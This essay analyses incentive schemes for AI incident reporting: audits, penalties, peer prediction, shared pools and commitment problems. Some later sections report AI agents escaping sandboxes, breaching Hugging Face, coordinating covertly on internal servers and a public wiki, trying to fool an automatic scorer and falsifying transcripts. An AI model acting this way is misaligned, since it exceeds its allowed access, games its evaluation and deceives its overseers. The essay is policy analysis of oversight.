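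Suppose a developer can inflate its apparent θ by d, perhaps by padding its legal bills, at a cost of 2d². If the regulator requires evidence of θ = 2 for the shallow contract, a low-cost developer has to spend 2 to qualify. That reduces its rent from 5.56 to 3.56 and raises the regulator's average payoff to 34.33. If the regulator instead requires evidence of θ = 2.5, the high-cost developer has to inflate its θ by 0.5 and needs 0.5 in extra reward to cover the cost. The low-cost developer has to inflate by 1.5, which costs it 4.5. Its rent falls by another 2, to 1.56, and the average payoff rises to 35.08. The stricter requirement adds more to the low-cost developer's cost than to the high-cost developer's because each further increase in d costs more than the last.

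Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, found a similar effect in tests for approval. The best test sets a stricter standard than the one the examiner cares about, and some candidates who meet the real standard falsify their results to pass. It also gives candidates below the real standard some chance of approval, so they have less reason to falsify.

A public agency could hardly adopt a rule that required honest companies to pad their bills. The calculation is still a useful warning, because a regulator that sets a very strict standard of proof may unintentionally lead them to do the same.

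### Mistaken auditors

Auditors make mistakes. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly condemn 5 per cent of honest reports. To deter the high-cost developer with a fine of 100, the regulator must then audit 45 per cent of deep reports instead of 36 per cent. An honest low-cost developer expects to lose 3.47 to false findings, more than half of its 5.56 profit. It would lose only 0.69 on the shallow contract, where audits are rarer and it has less to forfeit, so it would switch.

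The regulator can prevent the switch by raising the two rewards to 59.26 and 11.85 and auditing slightly more often to match. It would recover the extra reward money from the honest developers it wrongly penalises, so on average it would lose only the cost of the additional audits. Heavier fines with fewer audits would concentrate honest developers' losses on fewer companies without reducing the expected loss for each, and some of the companies fined might leave a voluntary scheme.

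Auditors are most likely to make mistakes when they have to rely on judgement. They can check whether a log is complete with few errors, but two competent engineers may disagree about a root cause. Meir and colleagues found that noisy checks make their problem much harder. They turned to scoring rules, which pay people according to how close their report is to what the check finds and are designed so that honesty gives the best expected score. For a root-cause analysis, the developer might state how confident it is in each finding, with part of the reward depending on whether a rerun confirms it.

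### Auditors that the developer pays

Some auditors may miss falsified reports because they would rather not find them. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) criticises plans for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that governments would license to certify AI developers. Under most of these plans, developers would choose and pay their own verifier. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop for a lenient rating.

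Plans for licensed verifiers have made some progress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain them. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court. A California bill to shield certified developers from lawsuits failed. The auditors that six companies promised the White House in December will also work for the companies they audit.

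In the running example, with a fine of 100, the chance of auditing and catching a faked deep report has to be at least 36 per cent. If a lenient auditor reports only half the fakes it sees, the regulator has to audit 71 per cent of deep reports. If the auditor reports fewer than 36 per cent of the fakes, even auditing every report is not enough.

A regulator could apply the penalty rule to auditors too. If an auditor expects to gain 30 in future business by passing a falsified report, and the regulator rechecks one audit in ten, the penalty when a recheck exposes the auditor must be at least 300 to deter it. Weil doubts that governments have the expertise to police verifiers this way, and notes that if they had it, much of the case for private verifiers would disappear.

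Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk also pays when its assessment is wrong. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Insurers have less incentive to assess the risk of extreme catastrophes accurately, because these would bankrupt them along with the developer. Weil accepts that public oversight would still have to cover such cases.

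An insurer wants to know about near misses because they help predict claims, but it will probably charge more to a developer that reports many of them, which adds to the private cost of disclosure. The insurer also has little reason to share what it learns with competitors, so a regulator would still need a separate rule to get the reports into a common pool.

### Lying about an AI model

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to AI companies. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studies a company that insures the actions of its AI agents and may lie about which model they run on. In the main example, agents issue $1,000 in refunds. The insurer charges $500 if the company declares a reliable model and $700 if it declares a less reliable one, so lying saves $200. If monitoring exposes the lie 30 per cent of the time, the smallest penalty that deters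 it is $200/0.3, or about $667. When several types of company might make the same false declaration, the penalty has to deter the type whose gain from lying is largest relative to its chance of detection.

The result assumes that every profitable lie has some chance of detection, that the insurer never penalises an honest company, and that each company keeps the same model for the whole policy. Chen shows that no finite penalty deters a profitable lie that nobody can detect. A developer could tell such a lie by erasing a near miss from its own logs.

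Chen also examines ways to avoid charges without outright lying. If refunds of up to $100 are free, a company can split a $1,000 refund into ten parts and pay nothing, unless the insurer adds them together. A developer could likewise split one serious incident into ten minor ones to stay below a reporting threshold. Another problem is commands that the insurer's software cannot read, which one model in the tests produced about 36 per cent of the time. If the insurer treats these failures as harmless and charges nothing, it can reward the less reliable model. Charging a fee for each failure reverses that. By the same logic, an incident regulator should not treat unreadable logs as a clean audit.

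*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* deals with companies whose models may break a rule, such as a limit on unfairness. Each company pays a fee to enter the market, and the amount it may earn, up to a cap, depends on how its model performs on a sample of test cases. The regulator wants compliant companies to expect a profit and non-compliant ones to expect to break even at best. In one experiment the fee was 15 and the cap 250. If a licence lets a company earn the full cap when its model passes a test and nothing when it fails, a non-compliant model must pass no more than 6 per cent of the time.

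The paper proves that such a scheme exists only if the set of forbidden results includes its own boundary and mixing non-compliant models can never produce results that count as compliant. Checklists often fail the second condition. Suppose a model needs 80 points on each of two tests. One model scores 70 and 100, and another 100 and 70, so both fail. A company that sends each query to one of them at random averages 85 on both tests and passes. The regulator can prevent this by also forbidding every such mixture, but this excludes some companies that comply. Alternatively, it can set its threshold on a weighted average of the two scores.

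This approach assumes that companies know how their own systems will perform and that they respond rationally to expected profit. The regulator can judge compliance from a system's outputs, so it needs no access to the internals. But it can't draw a fresh sample of past incidents, because the developer holds most of the evidence about them. The approach is therefore better suited to testing whether a developer has fixed a fault than to checking its account of what went wrong.

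## Checking reports against each other in a shared pool

An audit compares a developer's report with the developer's own records. A body that pools incident reports can also compare it with reports from others, because a victim, an evaluator or another developer that ran the same test often has evidence of a serious failure. The body could use those reports to learn how much a developer really loses by disclosing, or to check whether an incident happened as described.

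### Taking back the rent

Suppose two developers in the running example tend to have similar costs, perhaps because they face the same courts and use the same logging software. Each is equally likely to be low-cost or high-cost, and there is an 80 per cent chance that both are the same type. The regulator can again verify depth but not cost. It wants to pay 50 for depth 10 and 25 for depth 5, but a low-cost developer would then take the shallow contract and make a profit of 12.5.

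The regulator can prevent this by making the shallow reward depend on the other developer's choice. The reward is 29.17 if the other also chooses the shallow contract and 8.33 if the other chooses the deep one. A high-cost developer expects the other to choose the shallow contract with probability 0.8, so its average reward is 0.8 × 29.17 + 0.2 × 8.33, or 25, which covers its cost. A low-cost developer expects the other to choose the deep contract with probability 0.8, so its average reward on the shallow contract would be 0.2 × 29.17 + 0.8 × 8.33, or 12.5. This equals its cost, so it gains nothing by posing as a high-cost developer. The regulator gets depths of 10 and 5 without paying any rent, and its average payoff rises from 33.33 to 37.5.

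In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) worked out when a seller can do this to bidders who know something about one another. The condition is convex independence, which means that no type's beliefs about the other bidders are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Two types with different beliefs always satisfy it. It would fail if there were a third developer at θ = 1.5 whose beliefs lay halfway between those of the other two, because any bet that was fair to the middle developer and bad for the low-cost one would have to favour the high-cost one.

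The condition puts no limit on the size of the bets, and they grow quickly as the link between the developers weakens.

| Chance that both developers are the same type | Shallow reward if the other goes shallow | Shallow reward if the other goes deep |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26.56 | 10.94 |
| 80% | 29.17 | 8.33 |
| 60% | 50 | −12.5 |
| 51% | 331.25 | −293.75 |
| 50% | No reward works | No reward works |

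At 51 per cent, an honest high-cost developer would pay almost 300 nearly half the time, on top of the 25 it spent on its report. No company would join a voluntary scheme on those terms. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites an earlier proof by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or dislike risk. Small bets can still help. If the regulator could never make a developer lose more than 5 overall, then at 80 per cent it could cut the low-cost developer's rent from 5.56 to 1.81 and raise its own average payoff to 35.21.

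### What the regulator would have to know

The regulator and the developers also all have to know the 80 per cent figure. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists this shared, exact knowledge among the assumptions that critics blame for the result. In *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) find that when the designer knows only a range for each type's beliefs, full extraction is still possible if the uncertainty is small, but not if it is large enough.

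In the example, suppose the regulator knows only that the chance of a match is between 70 and 90 per cent. It has to plan for 70, with shallow rewards of 34.38 and 3.13. Those still deter the low-cost developer, but if the true figure is 80 per cent, the high-cost developer makes an average profit of 3.13. If either type might think the other developer is equally likely to have high or low costs, no pair of rewards works. Lopomo and colleagues show that when the types' possible beliefs overlap enough, the designer may have to offer everyone the same contract.

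A developer's beliefs about other companies may also reveal too little about its own costs. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that full surplus extraction depends on players' beliefs determining their preferences. A developer facing a lawsuit and one that isn't could easily hold the same beliefs about a third company's disclosure costs, in which case no bet on that company's report could distinguish them.

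Collusion is probably the worst problem in an industry with so few firms. If two low-cost developers both choose the shallow contract, each receives 29.17 for a report that cost it 12.5. They don't need an agreement, because once one developer always chooses the shallow contract, the other does best by choosing it too. The regulator then gets 20.83 from each, less than the 25 it would get from a single contract.

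Cremer and McLean's dominant-strategy version removes this temptation to follow. The regulator offers 62.5 for depth 10 and 25 for depth 5, whatever the other developer does. It also adds a side payment that depends only on the other's choice. The developer receives 4.17 if the other chooses depth 5 and pays 16.67 if the other chooses depth 10. A developer can't affect its own side payment, so it may as well choose honestly. But two low-cost developers that agreed to choose depth 5 would make 16.67 each, whereas two honest ones would lose 4.17 each. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, allow for such agreements in a model of public goods and find that the best scheme that withstands them must distort what people supply. The distortions fade only as the types become almost perfectly correlated.

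### Scoring one report against another

A body that pools incident reports may care less about costs than about whether developers report incidents at all. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a method that rewards people for honest reports when nobody can check the truth. It treats each report as a forecast of what someone else will report and pays according to the forecast's accuracy.

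Suppose developers A and B run their models through the same outside test, and each then searches its own logs for a breakout. Both find one in 12 per cent of tests, only A does in 8 per cent, only B does in 8 per cent, and neither does in the rest. The chance that B has found a breakout is therefore 60 per cent if A has found one and 10 per cent if A has not. The body treats A's report of a breakout as a forecast of 0.6 for B's report, and A's report of nothing as a forecast of 0.1. It pays A 20 × (1 − error²), where the error is the difference between the forecast and B's report, counted as 1 for a breakout and 0 for nothing.

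| | B reports a breakout | B reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A reports a breakout | 16.8 | 12.8 |
| A reports nothing | 3.8 | 19.8 |

If B is honest and A has found a breakout, A expects 15.2 for reporting it and 10.2 for hiding it. The difference covers a disclosure cost of up to 5. If A has found nothing, it expects 18.2 for saying so and 13.2 for inventing a breakout. The scoring doesn't require anyone to establish what happened in the test.

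Both developers can earn more by never reporting anything than by reporting honestly. If neither reports, each collects 19.8 every time and spends nothing on disclosure. If both are honest, each averages 17.6 before disclosure costs. The body can make joint silence less attractive by subtracting 19.8 from A's payment whenever B reports nothing. A's incentives don't change, because the deduction doesn't depend on A's report, but joint silence now earns zero and honesty earns 1.76 on average before disclosure costs. Silence can still persist, because a developer that reports alone pays 7 plus the cost of disclosure. If both developers invented reports, each would earn 16.8, so the body would also have to demand logs that developers can't fabricate.

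Xi Alice Gao and colleagues observed this problem in a controlled online experiment with peer prediction in 2014, where participants coordinated on uninformative answers. Most participants told the truth when their pay didn't depend on a peer's answer.

Because peer prediction rewards agreement, it would collect reports of common faults but discourage reports of new ones, which other developers most need to hear about. If A's model broke out because of something unusual in its own training, A has little reason to expect that B saw the same thing. Under the table above, A does better to hide a breakout if it thinks there is less than a 35 per cent chance that B found it too, even if disclosure is free.

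Severity is harder to score than a yes-or-no answer. Tian shows that peer scores can keep reports honest when there are finitely many types with distinguishable predictions, but that a fixed quadratic score may not deter very small lies when types vary continuously. The penalty for misstating severity by d grows with d², while the gain may grow in proportion to d. If understating severity by d reduces a developer's legal exposure by d and lowers its score by 10d², the developer will understate by 0.05.

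Breakouts are also too rare for anyone to estimate the probabilities well. ComplexDiscovery reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had reached outside systems. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed comparing how often two people agree on the same question with how often they agree on unrelated ones, so that always giving the same answer earns nothing. That works for large batches of routine judgements, but a pool might take years to collect enough shared cases of breakouts.

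### The breach of Hugging Face

The fullest comparison of independent accounts so far came from OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and it depended on physical evidence rather than scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in May 2026 on an internal server intended for installing software. Some of the agents were stuck on tasks they could not complete. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the server the same way, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The server crashed on 4 July. OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator control, took the server offline and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July, before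 the leaders responsible for incident response had understood what the message board meant.

The agents got back onto the internet the next day through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that autonomous agents had attacked the company and that it had told law enforcement. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

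The two companies realised three days later that they were investigating the same event. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its own investigation had identified them as stolen. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its records. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

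The early accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI differed greatly in depth. Hugging Face followed up with a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post and promised more (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face, the victim, could describe what the attackers did on its systems, but only OpenAI, the developer, had the agents' reasoning.

Three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas early coverage, such as The Decoder's, had described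 them as stealing solutions to a benchmark. A developer trying to prevent a repeat would need to know the agents' motive, because hiding the solutions better would not have removed it.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, making it look as if they had run a different command. The cases it saw were small tests, but a regulator that treats a developer's logs as hard evidence has to consider that the system under investigation may have altered them.

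An investigator that needs the developer's permission is a weaker check than a victim with its own logs. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in computing credits, and OpenAI twice invited it back to fill gaps in the data. But OpenAI set the dates to be covered and could redact non-public information. METR's remit excluded the May message boards and the quality of OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings relies on OpenAI's own statements. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting.

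### Witnesses who disagree, or wait

Outsiders also observed other cases in 2026. In late August, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had turned a little-used German programming wiki into a message board. TechSpot reports that the group's data covers 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names between 11 May and 2 July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more such sites. These researchers had no obligations to the developer and needed no access to its systems, but they could see only what the agents had left in public.

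It can be difficult even to tell that two reports describe the same event. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-written summaries, and it has two entries for the wiki. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts the start in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the episode in spring 2024. A pool that paid for agreement would treat these as two incidents, or as one incident with an unreliable reporter.

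Irregular's faulty test came closest to the peer-prediction example, since it was run on models from four developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually only after hundreds of turns. One developer could therefore have run the same test as another, searched honestly and found nothing.

The parties also emphasised different causes. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the developers pointed to a misconfiguration. Irregular stressed the clash of company names as well as the accidental internet access. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how the tests should run. These accounts may all be honest, and a score that penalised disagreement would have encouraged the parties to agree on one story before filing.

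Irregular waited to release its own account until after its customers' disclosures, out of respect for their processes. A pool can't rely on an evaluator as an independent source if the evaluator waits for the developers it is supposed to check. The pool could require evaluators to file directly and immediately, and keep each evaluator's report sealed until the developer has also filed.

The Hugging Face case suggests that comparing stolen credentials, server names and timestamps is more promising than checking whether reports agree on causes. These details either match or they don't, and a developer can't guess them by predicting what a rival will report. Developers and victims could submit them in scrambled form, so that the pool could detect matches without reading the secrets. The more reliable agent attribution that GovAI recommends would make such matches easier. A developer that omitted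 an incident would then risk exposure by a victim's report, but a developer would lose nothing by reporting a failure nobody else had seen. Near misses inside a developer's network would produce no matches, so the pool would still need random audits to catch them.

### Access as a reward

A pool can also reward its members with information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that only developers that contribute reports should receive them. The value of this reward depends on how many others have joined.

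Suppose there are ten developers, five of each type. Membership requires reports of depth 5, which cost a low-cost developer 12.5 and a high-cost one 25, and each other member's reports are worth 4 to a reader. Three levels of membership can then sustain themselves:

| Members | What a low-cost developer gets from joining | What a high-cost developer gets from joining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
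| None | 0, at a cost of 12.5 | 0, at a cost of 25 | Nobody joins |
| The five low-cost developers | 16, at a cost of 12.5 | 20, at a cost of 25 | High-cost developers stay out |
| All ten | 36, at a cost of 12.5 | 36, at a cost of 25 | Everybody stays |

An empty pool therefore doesn't prove that developers have nothing to gain from sharing. If developers look only at current membership, the regulator could use temporary payments to fill the pool. The first four low-cost developers would need 12.5, 8.5, 4.5 and 0.5 to join, and the fifth would join without payment. The next two, with high costs, would need 5 and 1, after which the rest would join unpaid. The total is 32, whereas buying depth 5 from all ten at the single-contract price would cost 250. The regulator could avoid these payments by collecting promises to join that take effect only when all ten have signed, provided the developers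 trusted one another's reports to be worth reading.

Without the reciprocity rule, free riding would unravel the pool. A developer that could read everything without contributing would save the 12.5 or 25 that reporting costs it, even though its reports would be worth 36 to the other nine. Members can also free-ride by filing thin reports. A report of depth 1 costs at most 1, so unless the pool graded access by the depth of each member's reports, the developers would all file short notices.

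However, grading access would not necessarily sort developers by cost. Access appeals most to developers with much to learn, whose own reports may be the least useful to others. A leading developer with excellent logs may have already encountered most of the failures its rivals report. If each rival's reports were worth only 1 to it, even a full pool would offer it 9, less than its cost of 12.5.

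Withholding lessons from outsiders also creates a risk for the public rather than the developers, because a non-member may repeat a failure that the pool already understands. A sensible compromise would be to send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve the detailed analyses for members.

### What rivals do with the reports

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes sending commercially sensitive details of training and development only to government, and letting other developers see information on risks, harms and mitigations. It acknowledges that the two kinds of information are hard to separate. An alignment technique can be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage, and a good root-cause analysis may have to explain how the developer trained the model.

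Economists studied similar problems when the US government encouraged companies to share information about cyberattacks through industry centres. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in 2003 that firms that share this information each spend less on security, though they may still be more secure because they learn from one another. Without further incentives, each firm prefers to use the others' information and withhold its own, and the group spends too little on security. Similarly, an AI developer might search its own logs less carefully because it expects warnings from the pool.

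Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2005. In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when firms' products are closer substitutes. That seems to favour a pool for frontier AI, where customers can switch models fairly easily. But while a firm that reports a cyberattack is usually describing what a criminal did to it, an AI developer would often be describing a defect in its own product, which a rival could use to win over its customers. A neutral collector that removes names would help less than it does in aviation, because there are so few AI developers that a reader might identify the source from the technical details.

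There isn't yet enough evidence to tell which model fits. In a 2017 survey of research on sharing cyber-risk information, Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme found that many theoretical papers assumed sharing was beneficial, and that empirical validation was often missing. A new AI pool could help by recording, from the start, whether members that read about a failure later avoided it.

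## Repeated reporting and promises a regulator cannot keep

If a developer reports every year, the regulator can learn its costs. The menus so far are designed for a regulator that either makes its offer once or has commitment, meaning that it keeps to the contracts it announced even after it learns the developer's costs. A developer that takes the deep contract this year reveals that its costs are low, and a regulator without commitment can then pay it less next year.

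Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studied it in centrally planned economies, where firms produced less than they could because planners used their past output to set their next targets.

### Two years of the running example

Suppose each developer has one incident this year and one next year, both years count equally, and a developer can leave after the first year. The regulator can verify depth, but it sets new contracts each year.

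If the low-cost developer takes the deep contract in the first year, the regulator learns that θ = 1 and offers it only 50 for depth 10 in the second, which eliminates its rent of 5.56. If it takes the shallow contract instead, the regulator concludes that θ = 2 and offers 25 for depth 5, which costs a low-cost developer only 12.5. Hiding its type therefore earns the developer 18.06 in total, 5.56 this year and 12.5 next year. To persuade it to reveal its type, the regulator must pay 68.06 for the first deep report, which is 12.5 more than in the one-off menu.

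The extra payment is more than twice the rent the developer loses. In the one-off menu, the regulator keeps the shallow contract at depth 3.33 to limit the low-cost developer's rent. Once the regulator believes it faces a high-cost developer, it no longer has a reason to do that and raises the depth to 5, which makes hiding more profitable.

| Arrangement | Low-cost developer's profit over two years | Regulator's average payoff over two years |
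|---|---|---|
| Regulator commits to the original menu for both years | 11.11 | 66.67 |
| No commitment, 68.06 for the first deep report | 18.06 | 64.58 |
| No commitment, a single contract in the first year | 18.06 | 58.33 |
| No commitment, the original menu in the first year | 11.11 | 55.56 |

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) shows in a similar model that a regulator that can commit to future contracts should offer the same menu every year and ignore what it has learned. A regulator that cannot commit but still offers the original menu does worst. Low-cost developers take the shallow contract in the first year, because the deep one pays them no more and would cost them next year's rent. Paying them to reveal their costs takes only 2.08 from the regulator over two years, so the ratchet effect causes large losses here mainly when the regulator fails to account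 for it.

Repeated reporting can do more harm to a simpler reward scheme. Freixas and colleagues study a scheme that combines a fixed sum with a flat rate per unit of output. They find that, under fairly standard conditions, the first-year rate should be at least as high as in a one-off scheme, because a higher rate makes hiding more expensive. In the running example, the best one-off scheme of this kind charges a joining fee of 14.06 and pays 7.5 per unit of depth. A low-cost developer that hides loses 7.03 this year but gains at least 14.06 next year. Getting every low-cost developer to reveal itself would require a rate of about 14.1, although a unit of depth is worth only 10.

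### Taking the reward and leaving

A high-cost developer won't file the deep report for a first-year reward of 68.06, because the report would cost it 100. But the reward has to rise with the number of incidents still to come. Suppose the second period brings four incidents, all covered by terms the regulator sets at the start of that period. Hiding is then worth 5.56 plus four times 12.5, so the reward for the first deep report must be 105.56. A high-cost developer can file that report, make a profit of 5.56 and leave when the regulator next offers it 50.

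In *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015) model a high-cost seller who may trade large volumes at high prices early on and then breach the contract. They call this strategy "take-the-money-and-run". Laffont and Tirole likewise found that, with two types, the regulator may have to worry about each type posing as the other.

Paying high-cost developers more to stay on the shallow contract doesn't help, because low-cost developers could take that contract too, and the reward for the deep contract would have to rise by the same amount. The regulator can instead demand a deeper first report. With four later incidents, a depth of about 10.5 is enough to keep high-cost developers out of the deep contract, and the waste is small. With ten, the depth would have to be about 16, far beyond the point where more detail is worth its cost.

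This remedy also fails when there are many types. Suppose θ is spread evenly from 1 to 2 and the regulator uses the reward schedule derived earlier. A developer with θ = 1 that poses as θ = 1.1 loses 0.69 this year and gains 4.13 next year. If it poses as θ = 1.01, it loses 0.01 and gains 0.49. A steeper schedule would discourage small exaggerations, but developers with slightly higher costs would then understate their costs, collect the larger reward and leave. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-year scheme can get every type to reveal itself when types vary continuously.

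### Truthful only some of the time

With full commitment, the revelation principle lets the regulator consider only menus from which every developer chooses honestly. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that a regulator who cannot fully commit can still simply ask a developer for its type, and that the developer can still do no better than tell the truth. But the developer may do equally well by lying, and the best scheme may require it to lie some of the time.

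With four incidents in the second period, a scheme works well in which six in ten low-cost developers take the deep contract and the rest take the shallow one, which now has a first-year depth of 4.12. The regulator then knows that some developers on the shallow contract have low costs, so it sets that contract's second-period depth at 4.17 instead of 5. This makes it less profitable for developers to hide their low costs, and a payment of 93.20 is enough to get the first deep report from them. The same report would cost a high-cost developer 100, so no high-cost developer takes the deep contract for the first payment and then quits.

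Over all five incidents, the regulator's average payoff is 160.7. It would get about 158.3 if all or none of the low-cost developers revealed themselves, and 166.7 if it could commit. The low-cost developers are willing to split this way because both contracts earn them the same total profit. It is hard to see how a real regulator could arrange the right proportions, but the example suggests that it shouldn't always try to identify every low-cost developer in the first year.

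Bester and Strausz indicate in their working paper *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* that the result does not extend to several agents. That matters for a pool, where the terms offered to one developer may depend on another's report. Much of the newer theory avoids the difficulty by assuming commitment. Tian, for example, lets the principal commit to the whole scheme at the start.

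### Long contracts and reputation

A long contract fixes the terms for several years and lets the regulator change them only with the developer's consent. It also lets the regulator spread out the reward. If four more incidents followed the first, the low-cost developer could receive 61.11 for each of its five reports instead of 105.56 for the first and 50 for each of the others. A high-cost developer that filed one deep report and left would lose 38.89.

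Both sides may want to renegotiate. After the first year, the regulator and a developer on the shallow contract could agree to raise the contract's depth from 3.33 to 5 and share the gain. A low-cost developer that foresees this has more reason to hide its low cost. In the two-year example, renegotiation brings that developer's total profit back up from 11.11 to 18.06. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* describes the same problem between a firm and its insurer, where renegotiation helps both parties afterwards but damages the original contract's incentives. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* finds that renegotiation does no harm when a regulator can compare firms whose private information is correlated, though collusion would threaten that remedy because there are so few AI developers.

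Governments also find it hard to bind their successors, which is the simplest reason Laffont and Tirole give for assuming that a regulator cannot commit to future terms. The White House task force's liability advice initially covers only 12 months, so developers know that its terms may not last.

A regulator without a binding contract might still keep its word because it wants more reports. *Fragile Commitments* argues that regulators have historically kept their promises to companies mainly because they needed further investment from them. In the running example, a regulator that broke its promise to repeat the menu would gain 4.17 that year. If developers then refused to reveal their costs, it would have to offer a single contract instead and would lose 8.33 every year. An agency that expects to run the scheme for a decade would keep the promise, but an official about to leave might not.

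*Fragile Commitments* also recommends technologies that need small, repeated investments, so that a regulator never has everything it wants from a company. For incident data, that would favour regular reports over a single transfer of several years' logs.

### Coarse menus and secrecy

A regulator can also limit what it learns. Laffont and Tirole show that when firms' costs are similar, giving nearly all of them the same target in the first year is close to the best the regulator can do. The alternatives are very complicated and require precise knowledge of the firms.

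If costs vary more, the regulator can offer several contracts, but their required depths must be far enough apart. The two-contract menu described earlier requires depths of 7.32 and 4.23, and developers switch between the contracts at a θ of about 1.37. If there is a second year, a reward for the deeper contract large enough to attract developers just below that point would also attract those just above it, who would then leave. To keep them out, the deeper contract would have to require a depth of at least 8.45.

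Confidentiality can have the same effect as commitment. If the officials who set next year's rewards never find out which developer took which contract, they can only offer the original menu again. Low-cost developers can then reveal themselves for 55.56, and the regulator gets 66.67 over two years. Someone still has to check the reports and pay the rewards, so the body that collects reports must be separate from the one that sets terms and imposes penalties.

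The American guidance of October 2026 partly does this. As Hoefer notes, it creates channels for developers to share incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA, none of which enforces the state reporting laws.

Separation has limits, though. An enforcer might still recognise a developer from the technical details, and a court might order the collector to hand over a report. The enforcer also loses evidence it might need to stop a dangerous practice. The collector could pass on only warnings about continuing dangers, but developers would have to trust it to decide which dangers qualify.

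### Claimants outside the contract

A regulator can waive only its own penalties. A state attorney general, a foreign government or a company whose systems an AI agent damaged could still use a report the developer filed under the regulator's safe harbour.

Suppose there is one such claimant, and each unit of disclosure depth raises the developer's expected loss to it by 1. If the regulator keeps the depths at 10 and 3.33, it has to raise the deep reward from 55.56 to 65.56 and the shallow one from 11.11 to 14.44, and its average payoff falls from 33.33 to 26.67. Reducing the depths to 9 and 3 brings the payoff up slightly, to 27. With two such claimants, the highest payoff it can get is 21.33, at depths of 8 and 2.67. Claims that the regulator has no power to settle therefore make it pay more for any given depth and lead it to buy less disclosure.

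Immunity from one claimant may not be enough to make a developer report. Suppose a federal agency, a state and a private plaintiff would each take 10 from a developer that reports. Disclosure itself costs the developer 2, and staying silent costs it 15 on average.

- If nobody waives a claim, reporting costs 32.
- If the federal agency waives its claim, reporting costs 22, and the developer still stays silent.
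- If the state does so too, reporting costs 12, and the developer reports.

The federal agency's waiver is useless until the state also waives its claim. The state would prefer that others give up theirs, since it could then benefit from the reports and still collect its penalty. The plaintiff has even less reason to cooperate, because better incident data does not compensate it for its losses.

This makes it hard for a developer to value the leniency that the White House task force recommended. The federal government could help by persuading states to honour a common safe harbour, or by promising to compensate developers if another claimant used their reports against them. Compensation would raise the scheme's cost, and many voters would object to paying an AI company's damages.

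### The European inquiry

In the European Union, the AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the AI Act. OpenAI had notified the office of the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

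The Commission had not opened formal proceedings as of 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing them and could start in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

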